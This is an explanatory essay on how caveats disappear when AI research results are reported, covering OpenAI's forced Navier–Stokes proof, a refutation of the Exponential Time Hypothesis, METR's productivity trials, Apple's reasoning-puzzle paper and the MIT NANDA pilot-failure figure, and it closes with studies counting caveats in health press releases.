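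By August, Bloom's site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. Bloom's objection to Weil's post was correct, but a writer who still cites the episode as evidence that language models can only look up answers to Erdős problems is relying on an outdated caveat.

### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For a fluid of constant density, they are

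∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f and ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν measures the viscosity and f is any outside force, such as gravity. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side adds up its causes, which are pressure, friction within the fluid and the outside force. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed.

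A solution "blows up" if the flow starts smoothly but the speed somewhere grows without limit within a finite time. Suppose the speed at some point is 1/(T − t), where t is the time and T is the moment of blowup. The speed is 10 when 0.1 seconds remain and 1,000 when 0.001 seconds remain. No real fluid can do this, because real fluids consist of molecules, so the equations would stop describing real fluids in a blowup.

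Blowup would be easy to arrange if any outside force were allowed. A mathematician could write down an incompressible flow that reaches infinite speed, put it into the first equation and solve for the force, f. But that force would usually become infinite too, which makes the infinite speed unsurprising. The prize problem therefore requires a smooth force, one with no jumps, kinks or infinite values. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. The large terms in the equation cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

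The official problem, written by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, consists of four statements:

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite in all directions | None | Smooth flows always stay smooth |
| B | A pattern that repeats in all directions | None | Smooth flows always stay smooth |
| C | Infinite in all directions | Smooth force allowed | Some smooth flow breaks down |
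| D | A pattern that repeats in all directions | Smooth force allowed | Some smooth flow breaks down |

A proof of any of the four statements settles the prize problem. But A and C could both be true, because a fluid might never blow up by itself and still blow up when something pushes it in exactly the right way. OpenAI proved C and D, so its result did not show whether a fluid could blow up without a push.

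### Where OpenAI and the press mentioned the force

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) does not mention the force in its title, opening or explanation of the problem. The opening calls the proof "a solution" and says it shows that the equations can develop a singularity (blowup). The force first appears in the section on the result, which says plainly that "the fluid has a smooth force applied to it" and names statements C and D. In a summary post on X, OpenAI (2026) wrote that a fluid "can develop a singularity in finite time" and described the vortex, but did not mention the force.

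OpenAI was more explicit about a second result in the same announcement, a blowup its system had found in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI described this as "the unforced version, where no external force is applied", and repeated the distinction when comparing its result with a rival proof that did use a force. The company therefore knew that a result is stronger without a force, and it drew attention to the absence of a force when it had such a result.

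Headlines generally followed OpenAI's opening. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* and *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (Chivers, 2026) mentioned the prize money but not the force. Slashdot's *OpenAI Says It Has Cracked One of Math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) quotes the beginning of The New York Times's report, which also presents the problem as solved without naming a condition. These headlines were accurate, since OpenAI had solved the official problem, but readers would need to know the four statements to notice that anything was missing.

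Quanta Magazine clearly explained outside forces, and why they have to be smooth, in the middle of its article. But it wrote that the prize version asks what happens under a smooth force, which describes only C and D. It did not say that the question without a force remained open, so readers were not told that the condition limited the result. Smithsonian Magazine described the task as either proving that solutions always stay smooth or finding one situation in which they don't, which implies that any blowup would answer the whole question.

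Some smaller outlets reported the caveat. The Polish broadcaster TVP World included the smooth outside force in its first paragraph. The newsletter The Rundown AI explained that two of the four official statements permit a force, adding, "That scope matters." Other outlets may have left the force out because it sounds like a technical detail to anyone who does not know that specialists usually study the equations without one. Lack of space does not explain the omission, since these two outlets each covered the point in a sentence or two.

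The result's practical importance was also easy to exaggerate. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* said that the equations "are fatally flawed". Plus Magazine more cautiously wrote that "in some sense" the equations can break. Five days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) had written that a proof of blowup would not radically change how people model the weather or climate, because engineers and scientists already know from experience where the equations work.

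Stan (2026) warned readers of The Next Web, in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, that they had only OpenAI's word for the proof, which the company had first described to reporters on a call. This was a reasonable objection to the call, but the warning was out of date within hours, because OpenAI published the written proof the same day, along with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

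### Did OpenAI solve the wrong problem?

Two weeks later, the missing caveat made a headline in Scientific American. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reported that many experts found the use of a force unnatural. They wanted to know whether a fluid could blow up through its own motion, a question OpenAI's proof could not resolve. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said the Clay problem was settled but "the most important problem is unsolved".

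Howlett also reported a new proof by three mathematicians that OpenAI's method could never work without a force. The method needs a very specific force that would not occur in nature, and the blowup disappears if the force is removed. This is a stronger caveat than the one in OpenAI's post, where OpenAI disclosed the force but a reader could still have assumed that a little more work would make it unnecessary.

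Statement C of the prize problem allows an outside force, and Howlett wrote that OpenAI had "unambiguously" solved the problem in its original formulation. Fefferman, who wrote that formulation, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled by the solution. But someone who sees only the headline's words "wrong Navier-Stokes problem", or the line beneath about a "controversial loophole", could make the opposite mistake and conclude that the problem excludes outside forces and that OpenAI's proof does not count.

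Mathematicians also disagreed about whether adding an outside force makes the problem less realistic. Howlett wrote that mathematicians considered OpenAI's variant disconnected from reality, while Diego Córdoba, whose work led to the proof, said that every known fluid is subject to some outside force. Both points are reasonable, because outside forces are everywhere but the particular force in OpenAI's proof is unlikely to occur in nature.

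On 20 November the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, produced with heavy use of AI, of blowup without any outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a different strategy from OpenAI's. They used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Removing the force took a new approach, which fits the earlier finding that OpenAI's method could not be extended.

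The caveat still applies to OpenAI's September proof, but after 73 days it was no longer true that the Navier–Stokes equations were known to blow up only under an outside force. Silvestre's statement that the main problem was unsolved was out of date 60 days after Howlett's article appeared. A reader who finds that article through a search engine, or reads a chatbot's summary of it, may have no way to tell that its central claim is no longer true.

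### Who contributed to the proof?

OpenAI reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, and that a second model took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. Many of the reports included these figures. People's contributions received less attention, although OpenAI described several. Its researchers assigned the four official statements to different groups of agents. When the agents solved the Euler problem, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The researchers also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others.

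The proof also depended on earlier human work. Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build a blowup from an infinite series of layers. As Tao (2026) explains, each step adds a small, rapidly varying correction to the flow. The existing flow amplifies the correction until it dominates, and then the next step begins. The two mathematicians had produced blowups this way, but only with forces that were not smooth. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI and its rivals both relied heavily on this method and appeared to have made the force smooth. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The main text of OpenAI's post does not name either of them.

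The public dispute over credit concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had worked on related problems for almost a year using both companies' models. Late on 7 September they announced that they had proved blowup for several fluid equations, including the Euler equations with a smooth external force. OpenAI acknowledged that it had begun its own effort on 1 September after hearing rumours, which it later realised were about the pair's work. It also credited them with solving the forced Euler problem first.

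Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had entered into Codex. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster recalled that he was told the model did not look up user data, and that he asked again about training but got no answer. OpenAI wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. The company considered it unlikely that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, but said it could not rule this out.

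Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing the training data. The answer affects what the proof shows about OpenAI's model, but not whether the proof is correct. A model that found the decisive step by itself is more impressive than one that had learned from drafts of a closely related proof.

Axios put the dispute in its headline, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and several other outlets did the same. The news therefore gave much more prominence to who should get the credit than to what OpenAI had proved. Reporters can explain an accusation between rivals without any mathematics, which may be why the dispute displaced the outside force in the coverage.

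### A faster algorithm that no computer can use

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), an assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to find out whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps, so each additional variable doubles the work.

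Better algorithms than this exist, but in all the earlier ones the work still grew exponentially in the worst case. According to ETH, this is unavoidable, because there is some number c greater than zero such that every algorithm needs about 2^(cn) steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main part of the new algorithm's running time as

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

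The O hides a constant factor that does not depend on n. Since √log n grows faster than log log n, the exponent shrinks as a fraction of n and eventually falls below cn for any fixed c > 0, which contradicts ETH.

The word "eventually" is what makes the result useless in practice. Suppose, generously, that the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. The exponent then compares with that of exhaustive search as follows:

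| Number of variables | New exponent as a share of n |
|---|---|
| 2^16, or 65,536 | 100% |
| 2^64, or about 10^19 | 75% |
| 2^256, or about 10^77 | 50% |
| 2^1024, or about 10^308 | 31% |

Even with this favourable constant, the exponent falls to half only when the puzzle has almost as many variables as the observable universe has atoms, which physicists estimate at about 10^80. Even at that size, a computer would need an impossibly long time to finish.

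In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the paper's own settings to calculate how large a problem must be before the algorithm differs from exhaustive search. The version in the main text tries every combination for problems with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. A version in an appendix does so for problems with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions the variables must satisfy). Szeider notes that the paper does not give these thresholds, so the caveat was missing from the technical document itself until an outside expert supplied it within a day.

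The refutation changes what theorists can conclude about algorithms, though it does not change how fast computers run. Computer scientists had used ETH to argue that many other problems are hard, in results of the form "if ETH is true, then no fast algorithm exists for this problem". Those results have now lost their support.

### How headlines handled the refutation

ETH was an unproved assumption, but a headline can easily make it sound like an established principle. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) corrects its own headline by explaining that ETH is a conjecture, not a fundamental law. It also says near the top that the result did not provide a practical shortcut for every difficult problem.

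The technology site Engadget avoided the problem with a plain headline, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation soon after OpenAI's. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports, in a list of key points at the top of the article, that Anthropic's algorithm beats exhaustive search only for puzzles with more than 10^10000 variables and that the result has no practical use in the near term.

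The caveat about speed survived better here, even on small websites, than the caveat about the outside force did in September. This may be because reporters expect readers to ask whether a faster algorithm will speed up their computers or break their passwords, while few readers would think to ask whether an outside force was acting on the fluid.

Some reports kept a caveat about verification too long. On 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) still presented the result as unsettled. By 28 October, Computational Complexity, a blog run by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, had already called it "safe to assume" that the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was false. OpenAI had published a Lean proof, and two researchers had posted simpler proofs. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simplification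 a month later.

Lean proofs have one caveat. The computer checks the proof, but people must confirm that the formal statement means what the announcement claims. Szeider checked this for OpenAI's proof and found that the Lean statement was correct but gave a slightly weaker running time than the paper. The weaker version is still enough to refute ETH, so a headline that says a computer has verified the refutation is right, although the computer has not verified the exact formula in the paper.

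### The attempts that failed

OpenAI released a large collection of other mathematical results on 6 October. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) complained that the company's report referred to an "unreleased model" and the "same procedure" without explaining the procedure. He could not tell whether the model had produced each proof in one attempt or over many rounds of checking and correction. The report also gave no failure rate. Marcus concluded that the system might be a real step towards AGI, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that would not work outside mathematics.

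This objection doesn't affect whether the theorems are true. A theorem correctly proved after 99 failed attempts is as certain as one proved on the first, and Lean can discard the failures automatically. A mathematician who only wants the theorem has little reason to care about the failure rate.

Someone who wants to know how capable a model is needs to know what share of the problems it attempted it solved. Suppose a company publishes 300 proofs and leaves out the failures. The model's success rate would be 75% if it had attempted 400 problems, but 0.75% if it had attempted 40,000. DeepMind's report of solving 9 of 353 problems shows that a company can disclose the number of attempts in a few words.

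OpenAI had disclosed more about Navier–Stokes, including the number of agents, the time they took and the amount of text they produced. Its agents used about 300 billion tokens on all the problems they attempted that week, including about 130 billion on solving Navier–Stokes. But OpenAI had set out to test the model on every open Millennium Prize Problem and several others, and its post does not give the outcome for each. Scientific American reported that OpenAI released the prompt that had led to another of its proofs. That kind of disclosure would have answered part of Marcus's complaint.

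Tao, whose remarks Marcus published next to his own, had raised a different concern on 3 September. He warned that if AI produced most of a solution to a famous problem, it might do so in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". Mathematicians often value a hard problem for the methods they develop while trying to solve it. A proof that nobody understands may settle the question without providing those methods.

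OpenAI responded to concerns of this kind in its October announcement of the ETH result. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "raw research data" and says that the company had asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. This caveat is unusually candid for a company describing its own discovery, but the heading above the ETH result states without qualification that the hypothesis "is false".

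Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) carries a similar caveat in a more visible place. On the website Hexagon, it has two labels directly under its title. One indicates that AI wrote most of the text, and the other reads "Human understanding: some parts". Tao used a similar scale in November, ranking three new results by how well people had "digested" them. Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, an extension of a famous conjecture about prime numbers, ranked last. The proof existed only as an enormous Lean file, and mathematicians were still working out its strategy.

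## Reports of AI failure that lost their caveats

In the cases so far, the missing caveats mostly made AI look more capable than the evidence showed. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that researchers in natural language processing often understate what the best systems can do, because so many impressive scores had later proved misleading.

### Old failures presented as current limits

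One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 paper by Jia and Liang, who automatically added text to the passages in a reading test. The additions fooled the leading programs but not people. The best program they tested fell from 81 to 39 on a standard 100-point accuracy score. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on the same altered passages, halving the error. Yet an award-winning paper in 2020 cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

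Studies of a model's weaknesses also tend to appear long after its release. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. Five examined only BERT, released in 2018, and none examined a model released after summer 2019. BERT did slightly worse than chance on one test of common sense, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Anyone who surveyed the field in 2021 would therefore have compared the successes of new models with the failures of old ones.

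Some tests consist only of questions that a particular model got wrong. Such a test can help researchers find weaknesses, but the model scores zero on it by design, however able it is. A careful person could also score zero on a test built this way, since even careful people disagree with the official answer to some questions. Bowman found papers that cited low scores on these tests as evidence for general claims, such as that language models ignore negation, without mentioning how the questions had been chosen.

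Bowman gives two reasons why this does harm. A company that can see its software working will stop listening to researchers who say the software understands nothing, even when they correctly warn that it is biased. Governments and researchers also cannot prepare for much more powerful systems, including possibly catastrophic ones, if they misjudge what current systems can do. Both reasons are plausible, but Bowman measures neither effect. Bowman also accepts that hype is a real problem, probably worst in company publicity and the media.

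Bowman suggests that anyone who describes a failure should state which model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the testers set out to trick it. Bowman deliberately proposes no matching rule for successes. Developers repeat a successful test on each new generation of models, but they have less reason to repeat a failed one, so people can more easily miss that a reported failure is outdated.

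### METR's 19% slowdown

In July 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a widely cited result that was unflattering to AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 16 programmers completed 246 real tasks. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. A simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

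In the trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had predicted AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that these programmers overestimated AI's help than that AI slowed them by any particular amount.

Becker and colleagues warned readers not to conclude that:

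- AI tools rarely help programmers in general;
- AI would slow people down on small new projects or in unfamiliar code;
- future models would slow down these same programmers;
- the models of early 2025 could not have helped them with better instructions or tools.

METR (2025) later explained how it had tried to protect these caveats. Many readers of its earlier post about the length of tasks that AI can complete had taken a claim about software tasks that a computer can score to be about all tasks. This time METR expected people to share the main graph without the paper, so it put the programmers' experience, the size of the projects and the number of tasks into the title and subtitle. It considered a title saying only that developers overestimate the speedup, which was the better-supported finding, but decided that this would underplay the slowdown it had measured.

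The early coverage kept the caveats unusually well. Reuters (2025) specified "experienced" developers and "codebases familiar to them" in its opening sentence. TIME repeated the warning against generalising. Marcus quoted METR's list of limits in *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, although the result fit his doubts about AI.

At least one later retelling dropped the caveats. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) recalls that developers who used AI tools "were 20% slower than those who didn't". This leaves out that the developers were experienced and working on familiar code. It also describes two groups of developers, when each developer in the trial worked both with and without AI. The rounding to 20% may come from METR, which used that figure in the first line of its 2026 update.

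### METR's second experiment

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, and METR (2026) published the results the following February:

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same people, later tools | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, later tools | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR called the data an unreliable signal. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. If these were the people and tasks that AI helps most, the experiment underestimates the speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from joining. Some participants ran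 AI agents in the background while doing other work, and had trouble saying how long each task took.

This time the lost caveats made AI look better. Bowley (2026) reported in *METR's developer productivity research* that people were posting about an "18% productivity boost". That figure came from ten programmers, its uncertainty interval included a slowdown, and METR had said not to rely on it. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), produced speedup estimates from 5% to 25%, depending on its assumptions.

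METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but does not know by how much. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR doubts such figures, partly because participants in the first trial badly misjudged their own speed. The 19% slowdown remains a sound measurement of early-2025 tools in one setting. Citing it as a fact about today's tools repeats the mistake that Bowman described.

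### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published tests of "reasoning" models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on steadily harder puzzles. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 8 disks need 255.

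In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with 5 disks and began to fail at about 8. Each model's accuracy fell to almost zero on all four of the paper's puzzles once they were hard enough. As the models approached that point, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. The paper suggests that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but acknowledges in its limitations section that the puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

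News stories varied widely in how clearly they stated this caveat. ACS, the Australian Computer Society, mentioned puzzles in its headline and first sentence. Another Australian story, *Bombshell report into AI accuracy indicates your job is probably safe* (Molloy, 2025), opened with a "complete accuracy collapse" without mentioning puzzles, and turned the result into a prediction about employment, which the researchers had not studied. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Willison (2025) was less impressed and compared the work to the many trick questions that had already exposed weaknesses in language models.

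### Impossible puzzles and output limits

Within days, Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse came mainly from the test's design. Lawsen credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The comment's strongest point concerns River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, but Apple's researchers had tested such cases and counted them as failures by the models.

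Lawsen's other main point was that a model can write only a limited amount. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 15 disks needs roughly 328,000 tokens, while Apple allowed 64,000. But a solution for 8 disks needs only about 2,550, so the limit cannot explain a collapse that begins at 8 disks. Lawsen's first version assumed that models must write out the full list of moves at every step, which put the limit at 6 or 7 disks. After readers objected, Lawsen corrected the limit to 12 or 13 disks and argued instead that models choose to stop early, quoting a model's output that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

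Shojaee and colleagues replied in an appendix to a revised version of their paper. They removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks but pointed out that the first wrong move usually came early, at about move 40 of 255 for 8 disks. An illegal move is a mistake rather than a decision to save space. They also removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and said the models mostly failed from three pairs on, even though three pairs take only 11 moves to solve. They explained this removal by saying that a larger boat changes the structure of the puzzle. They did not plainly admit that the original puzzles were impossible, so a reader of the appendix gets a weakened caveat.

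In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time to remove the problem of length, but the model still struggled at around 8 disks. When they used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat that held four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, because few sequences of moves solve those puzzles. So Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, and Apple's researchers were at least partly right about the Tower of Hanoi. Apple had not tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its success with River Crossing does not show that the models Apple tested could have solved the small puzzles they failed.

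One remaining disagreement is about what counts as reasoning. Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. They nearly always succeeded, but there were too few trials for a firm result. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one does not show that a model can follow the steps itself. In their own tests, giving the models the solution method did not help. Someone who only wants the puzzle solved would reasonably prefer the program.

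The models in Apple's tests date from early 2025. The mathematical proofs that AI systems found in 2026 make it much harder to believe that AI faces a fundamental barrier to reasoning, even though some of those systems had help that Apple's tests did not allow, such as thousands of agents working together.

### The claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail

On 18 August, Estrada (*MIT report*, 2025) reported in Fortune that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. A pilot is a limited trial of a tool before a company adopts it. The figure came from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that develops technology for AI agents. The figure concerns custom tools built for a particular business task. Of the organisations sampled, 60% had evaluated such tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production.

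The 5% is therefore a share of all the organisations, most of which never ran a pilot. Out of 100 organisations, 20 would have run a pilot and 5 would have succeeded, so the success rate among those that ran one is 25%. The error started with MIT NANDA, which wrote of a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions" and applied the 5% to organisations in one place, pilots in another and tools in a third. It also reported that about 83% of pilots of general chatbots such as ChatGPT led to adoption. That figure is a share of pilots, so it is comparable with the 25% but not with the 5%.

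A custom tool counted as a success if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A useful tool with a modest effect could fail this test, and the test required no measurement, so the claim that 95% of organisations got "zero return" goes beyond the evidence. MIT NANDA described its figures as "directionally accurate" and based on interviews. It warned in a later section that its sample of 52 organisations might not represent the wider market.

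Five per cent of 52 organisations is two or three. If it was three, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 16%. The corrected rate is based on only the ten or so organisations that had run a pilot, so its interval is even wider, from about 11% to 60%.

### How the 95% spread

Estrada reported a sample of 150 interviews and 350 employees. Wiblin (2026) found that the report itself describes 52 interviews and a survey of 153 people. The source of the larger numbers is unclear, but Estrada's article still gave them in June 2026. Other journalists could not easily check them, because readers had to request the report through an online form. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, complained about the form and the data within weeks.

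The claim also became broader in Virtualization Review's headline, *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025), which referred to investments in general rather than pilots. On the same day, Fortune (2025) featured a more favourable finding from the report, that workers at more than 90% of the companies used personal chatbots for their jobs. Two days later, its AI editor, Kahn (2025), wrote in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* that investors had read only the headlines. Kahn explained that the report attributed the failures mostly to the way companies used AI, not to the models, and that NANDA might benefit from this conclusion. But Kahn repeated the 95% figure and the larger sample.

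In February 2026 Wiblin explained the mistake about pilots in detail and pointed out that the report's four authors were all working on AI agents, the technology it recommends. Like the suspicion that Anthropic used Mythos for marketing, this is a reason to check the claims, not to reject them. Wiblin then overcorrected, suggesting as a better headline that a quarter of custom AI projects "rapidly turn a profit". But the report counted remarks about productivity as well as profit, and the quarter comes from about ten organisations.

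### Do failures and successes lose the same caveats?

The cases suggest that they largely do:

| Missing information | Example of success | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The setting | AlphaStar played on one map | METR's programmers knew their code very well |
| What the percentage is a share of | Mythos's 72% was a share of trials, not of Firefox's flaws | NANDA's 95% included companies without a pilot |
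| The comparison | OpenAI compared scores from different test setups | Bloggers remembered METR's trial as comparing two groups of people |
| Restrictions or help | o3 worked through each puzzle 1,024 times | Apple's models could not use tools |

Studies that found AI speeds up programming have limits much like those of METR's study. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), the only task was to write a simple web server, which programmers finished 56% faster with AI. Becker and colleagues note that the task is unlike most programming and that models have probably seen many similar programs. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports on 96 Google engineers doing a more realistic task and estimates that AI made them about 21% faster. It describes its confidence interval as large and warns that the result might not apply to other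 tools or later dates. Reporting only that AI makes programmers 21% faster omits the same kind of information as reporting only that it makes them 19% slower.

It is less clear that different people repeat the flattering and unflattering versions. Companies have an obvious reason to publicise their successes, but the 95% figure came from people developing AI products, and Fortune published both kinds of story. Marcus kept METR's caveats although they weakened his case. In February Wiblin restored caveats that made AI look better, and in April he dropped caveats that made it look worse. This fits a habit of emphasising how capable AI is, but two episodes are too few to establish one.

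Only anecdotes are available on whether corrections spread further for claims of AI success or for claims of AI failure. OpenAI's Kevin Weil deleted the false claim about Erdős problems soon after an expert objected, while Estrada's figures stayed online for at least ten months. But the correction to GPT-4's bar exam percentile took a year. Birchtree's writer had seen METR's first result "all over the place" but came across the February update only much later. Settling the question would require counting how many people saw each claim and how many saw its correction.

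There is somewhat better evidence that reports of AI failure can go out of date without being updated. Bowman expected that few people would repeat a failed test on newer models. METR did repeat its trial, but found that some programmers now relied on AI so much that they wouldn't work without it, which made the original result harder to update.

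## Studies that count caveats in papers, press releases and news

The case histories show how a caveat can disappear but not how often, because people mostly write about the reports that went wrong. To find a rate, researchers have to collect reports before they know which are accurate, then check all of them for the same things. Most studies that do this by hand, comparing paper, press release and news story, are about health, and the main ones come from a team at Cardiff University.

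### Health news in Britain

Sumner and colleagues (2014) collected all 462 health-related press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 about published studies. These press releases led to 668 news stories. When a paper reported only a correlation, 33% of press releases made a stronger causal claim than the paper. Of the news stories based on those releases, 81% also did so, compared with 18% of stories based on the other releases. The gap was wider for press releases that described animal research as if it applied to people. Most of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in the press release.

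Two years later the team added 534 press releases from journals such as *The Lancet* and *Nature*, and used the combined set of 996 press releases and 1,250 stories to study caveats. Each set of paper, press release and stories took three to four hours to code using a sheet of 191 questions. Sumner and colleagues counted a caveat if any part of the text qualified the advice or the causal claim, for example by stating that a population study cannot prove that sugary drinks raise blood pressure.

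| | Advice | Causal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Press releases with a caveat | 15% (29 of 188) | 14% (62 of 428) |
| Stories with a caveat, if the press release had one | 47% | 46% |
| Stories with a caveat, if the press release had none | 8.5% | 10% |
| Press releases with a caveat that led to news | 48% | 63% |
| Press releases without a caveat that led to news | 56% | 47% |

A story was about five times as likely to contain a caveat if the press release had one, but more than half of the stories based on such releases still left it out. The paper also reports this difference as an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. For causal claims, the odds ratio in the body of the paper is 7.6, although the percentages, 46% and 10%, differ by a factor of less than five. The abstract gives 9.5 for the same comparison, which does not match the percentages.

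Caveats did not seem to reduce news coverage. Press releases with a caveat on a causal claim led to news more often than those without one. Those with a caveat on their advice led to news slightly less often, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Only 29 press releases had a caveat on their advice, so the data are also compatible with a drop in coverage of as much as 28 percentage points.

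The figure of about 15% does not show what share of caveats survived. The team looked for caveats in press releases and stories but not in the papers, so we don't know how many caveats the press officers could have dropped. The coders also recorded only whether a story had a caveat, not whether it was the same caveat as in the press release.

Reporters seem to have added many caveats themselves. Of 607 stories, 107 had a caveat on their causal claim. The rate was 46% when the press release had a caveat and 10% when it didn't, which implies that about a fifth of the stories came from press releases with a caveat. Those stories would account for about 60 of the 107, so roughly 45% of the stories with a caveat would have come from press releases without one. This estimate is rough because the team adjusted its percentages to allow for several stories sharing one press release.

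Two other results make it harder to treat a caveat as a sign of careful writing. Exaggeration was about as common in press releases with caveats as in those without, so a writer could overstate a claim and qualify it in the same text. Statements that supported a claim, such as a note that the researchers had allowed for body weight, also reached the news much as caveats did. They appeared in 48% of stories about causal claims when the press release included one and in 4% when it did not. Reporters may simply copy statements from the press release, whether they weaken the claim or strengthen it.

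These findings are correlational. A scientist who insists on a caveat in the press release may also repeat it to reporters, which could explain why it appears in the news. Sumner and colleagues add that journalists may notice caveats only because they are rare, and might ignore them if every press release had one. Randomised trials of press release wording can test such explanations more directly.

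### Later samples

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the work on exaggeration, but not the count of caveats, in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*. Two people coded each of 348 press releases that the same universities issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015. For causal claims, the link between press releases and news was as strong as before. When the press release contained exaggeration, 82% of news stories did too, compared with 16% when it did not. For animal research, the figures were 72% and 9%.

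The link disappeared for advice. Bratton and colleagues think their definition of exaggerated advice may be the reason. Suppose a paper links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, and a press officer adds a sensible warning not to eat too much of it. The coders would have had to record the warning as exaggerated advice because the paper gave none.

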